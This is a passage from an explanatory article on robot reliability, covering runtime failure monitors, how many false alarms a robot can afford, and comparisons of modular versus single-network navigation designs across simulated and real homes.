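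In 900 new runs, the share of missed failures stayed within the chosen limit at every setting, and even a limit of 5% caused almost no false alarms. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where it braked, it would have failed without braking.

Calibrating the monitor requires examples of failure, at least 20 for a limit of 5%. Its guarantee weakens if conditions differ from those in the calibration runs, for example if the runs included rain but not fog and the aircraft then flies into fog. The system also can't return to normal operation after an alarm, so even a brief false alarm ends the run.

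Monitors can use other warning signals, such as the output of the probe that detects VGGT's failed camera poses. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that computes a score from the internal numbers of a network controlling a robot arm. It raises an alarm only when the score stays above a threshold for three images in a row, so one noisy image can't trigger an alarm, but real alarms come slightly later. Its designers set the threshold so that only a small share of successful runs cause an alarm, which limits false alarms but not missed failures.

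Combining monitors catches more kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs a detector of erratic movement with one that checks whether the robot is making progress. But false alarms can add up. If each detector raises them in 5% of successful runs, the pair could do so in up to 10%. The pair also detects failures only as they happen, which may be too late for a robot about to drop a glass.

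### How many false alarms a robot can afford

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, compared the cost of missed failures and false alarms for simulated robot arms that stop and start over after an alarm. In simplified notation, the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor is still worth using is:

limit = F / (1 − F) × D × S / C

F is the share of runs that fail, and D is the share of failures that the monitor detects. S is the saving from stopping a failing run early, and C is the loss from restarting a run that would have succeeded. The researchers measured both in resets and assumed that the time a typical successful run takes is equivalent to a tenth of a reset.

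In one test, 13.7% of runs failed. A monitor that raised an alarm when the robot's hand had hardly moved for some time detected 88% of the failures, but on average only after 133 of 220 steps. Stopping then saved about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm cost about 1.24:

0.137 / 0.863 × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1%

The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7%, above the researchers' 5% target, so the robot would have done better to ignore it. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of good runs. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise the total penalty, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm in the final test.

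Most of these monitors had looked useful by the usual detection scores, partly because every failed run lasted until the time limit. A monitor that only counted steps could therefore separate failed runs from successful ones perfectly, but too late to save any time.

These figures don't include damage. Suppose each failure also caused damage as bad as five resets, and the alarm always came in time to prevent that damage. By the same reasoning, the robot could tolerate false alarms in about a third of its good runs, even though the penalty for a new attempt would also be higher. A robot handling mugs near a staircase should therefore have a much more sensitive monitor than an arm stacking plastic blocks.

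An alarm also has to come while the robot can still recover. The researchers restarted 66 failed runs from many saved points. Only 14 had a point where the chance of succeeding by simply continuing met a 50% threshold. When the arm could also pause, release the object, back away and try again, the number rose to 34. But in a test with a deliberately weakened arm, the same manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87, so recovery actions need testing as much as the monitors that trigger them.

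### One network instead of separate stages

Using a single network instead of separate components might prevent the errors that arise when one component passes its results to the next. For example, VGGT's internal numbers contain evidence of wrong camera poses that is missing from its output. A single-network policy could learn to use such evidence, and its training can adjust every part of the network to improve the final movement instead of a component score. But engineers lose the intermediate results that they could check or correct, and the network needs training examples that resemble the situations it will face in use.

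*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared the designs in six homes the robot had never seen. The robot made 60 attempts with each design to find objects such as a bed or a toilet.

| Design | Simulation | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stages, learned exploration | 81% | 90% |
| Separate stages, nearest frontier | 78% | 80% |
| Single network | 77% | 23% |

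The last row compares two different networks. The one that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten attempts in a real home. The researchers then chose another version for the six homes. It was trained for the robot's own camera and used an object-recognition network trained on real photos. This version scored 48% in simulation and 23% in the homes. That is still a large drop, whereas both systems with separate stages did slightly better in real homes than in simulation.

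Gervet and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the images. The exploration network in the best system receives a map of obstacles and objects, which looks much the same in a simulator and in a real home. The single network receives camera images, which look quite different in the two settings. In the researchers' tests, an object-recognition network trained on simulated images had a precision score of 0.45 in simulation and 0.10 on real images.

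The study is therefore strong evidence against training a single network on the simulated images available in 2022, but weaker evidence against single networks in general. The best system used separate stages, and errors in early stages still carried into later ones. Five of its six failures began with depth errors, including noise that made a doorway appear blocked on the map.

More recent general-purpose models navigate much better without separate stages. In the NavHarness tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 65.1% of tasks using only the current conversation, with no occupancy map or notes. Earlier systems with stored memories and exact positions from the simulator had scored between 46% and 73%, though most used weaker models. Astra omits most of the usual stages, but it isn't strictly a single-network policy because it reasons in text and calls movement tools.

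Restoring the map, notes and checks raised Astra's success to 83.7%. The older GPT-4o gained more, rising from 43.5% to 78.3%. But these additions removed a similar share of failures, between 52% and 62%, for each of the four models Zhao and colleagues tested, so the stronger models still benefited. Liu and colleagues' object-search policy also did better after they split perception and action between two models.

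Joint training shows its clearest advantage within the first stage, where feed-forward models outperform the older sequence of matching steps when there are few photos or the photos overlap little. In driving, neither UniAD's forecasts nor the tests of simulated dangerous events showed a clear advantage for joint training.

Single networks also control robot arms well in short tasks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested two, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which succeeded in 86% and 89% of runs across 481 variations of simulated tasks. The tests included no system with separate stages, so they don't show whether single networks perform better.

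Engineers can also get some of the benefit of joint training without removing a hand-off. For example, Sharma and colleagues kept their robot's depth network but trained the next stage on that network's actual errors. None of these studies repeated the comparison in the six homes with a current network trained on real images, so they don't show which design would be more reliable there now.
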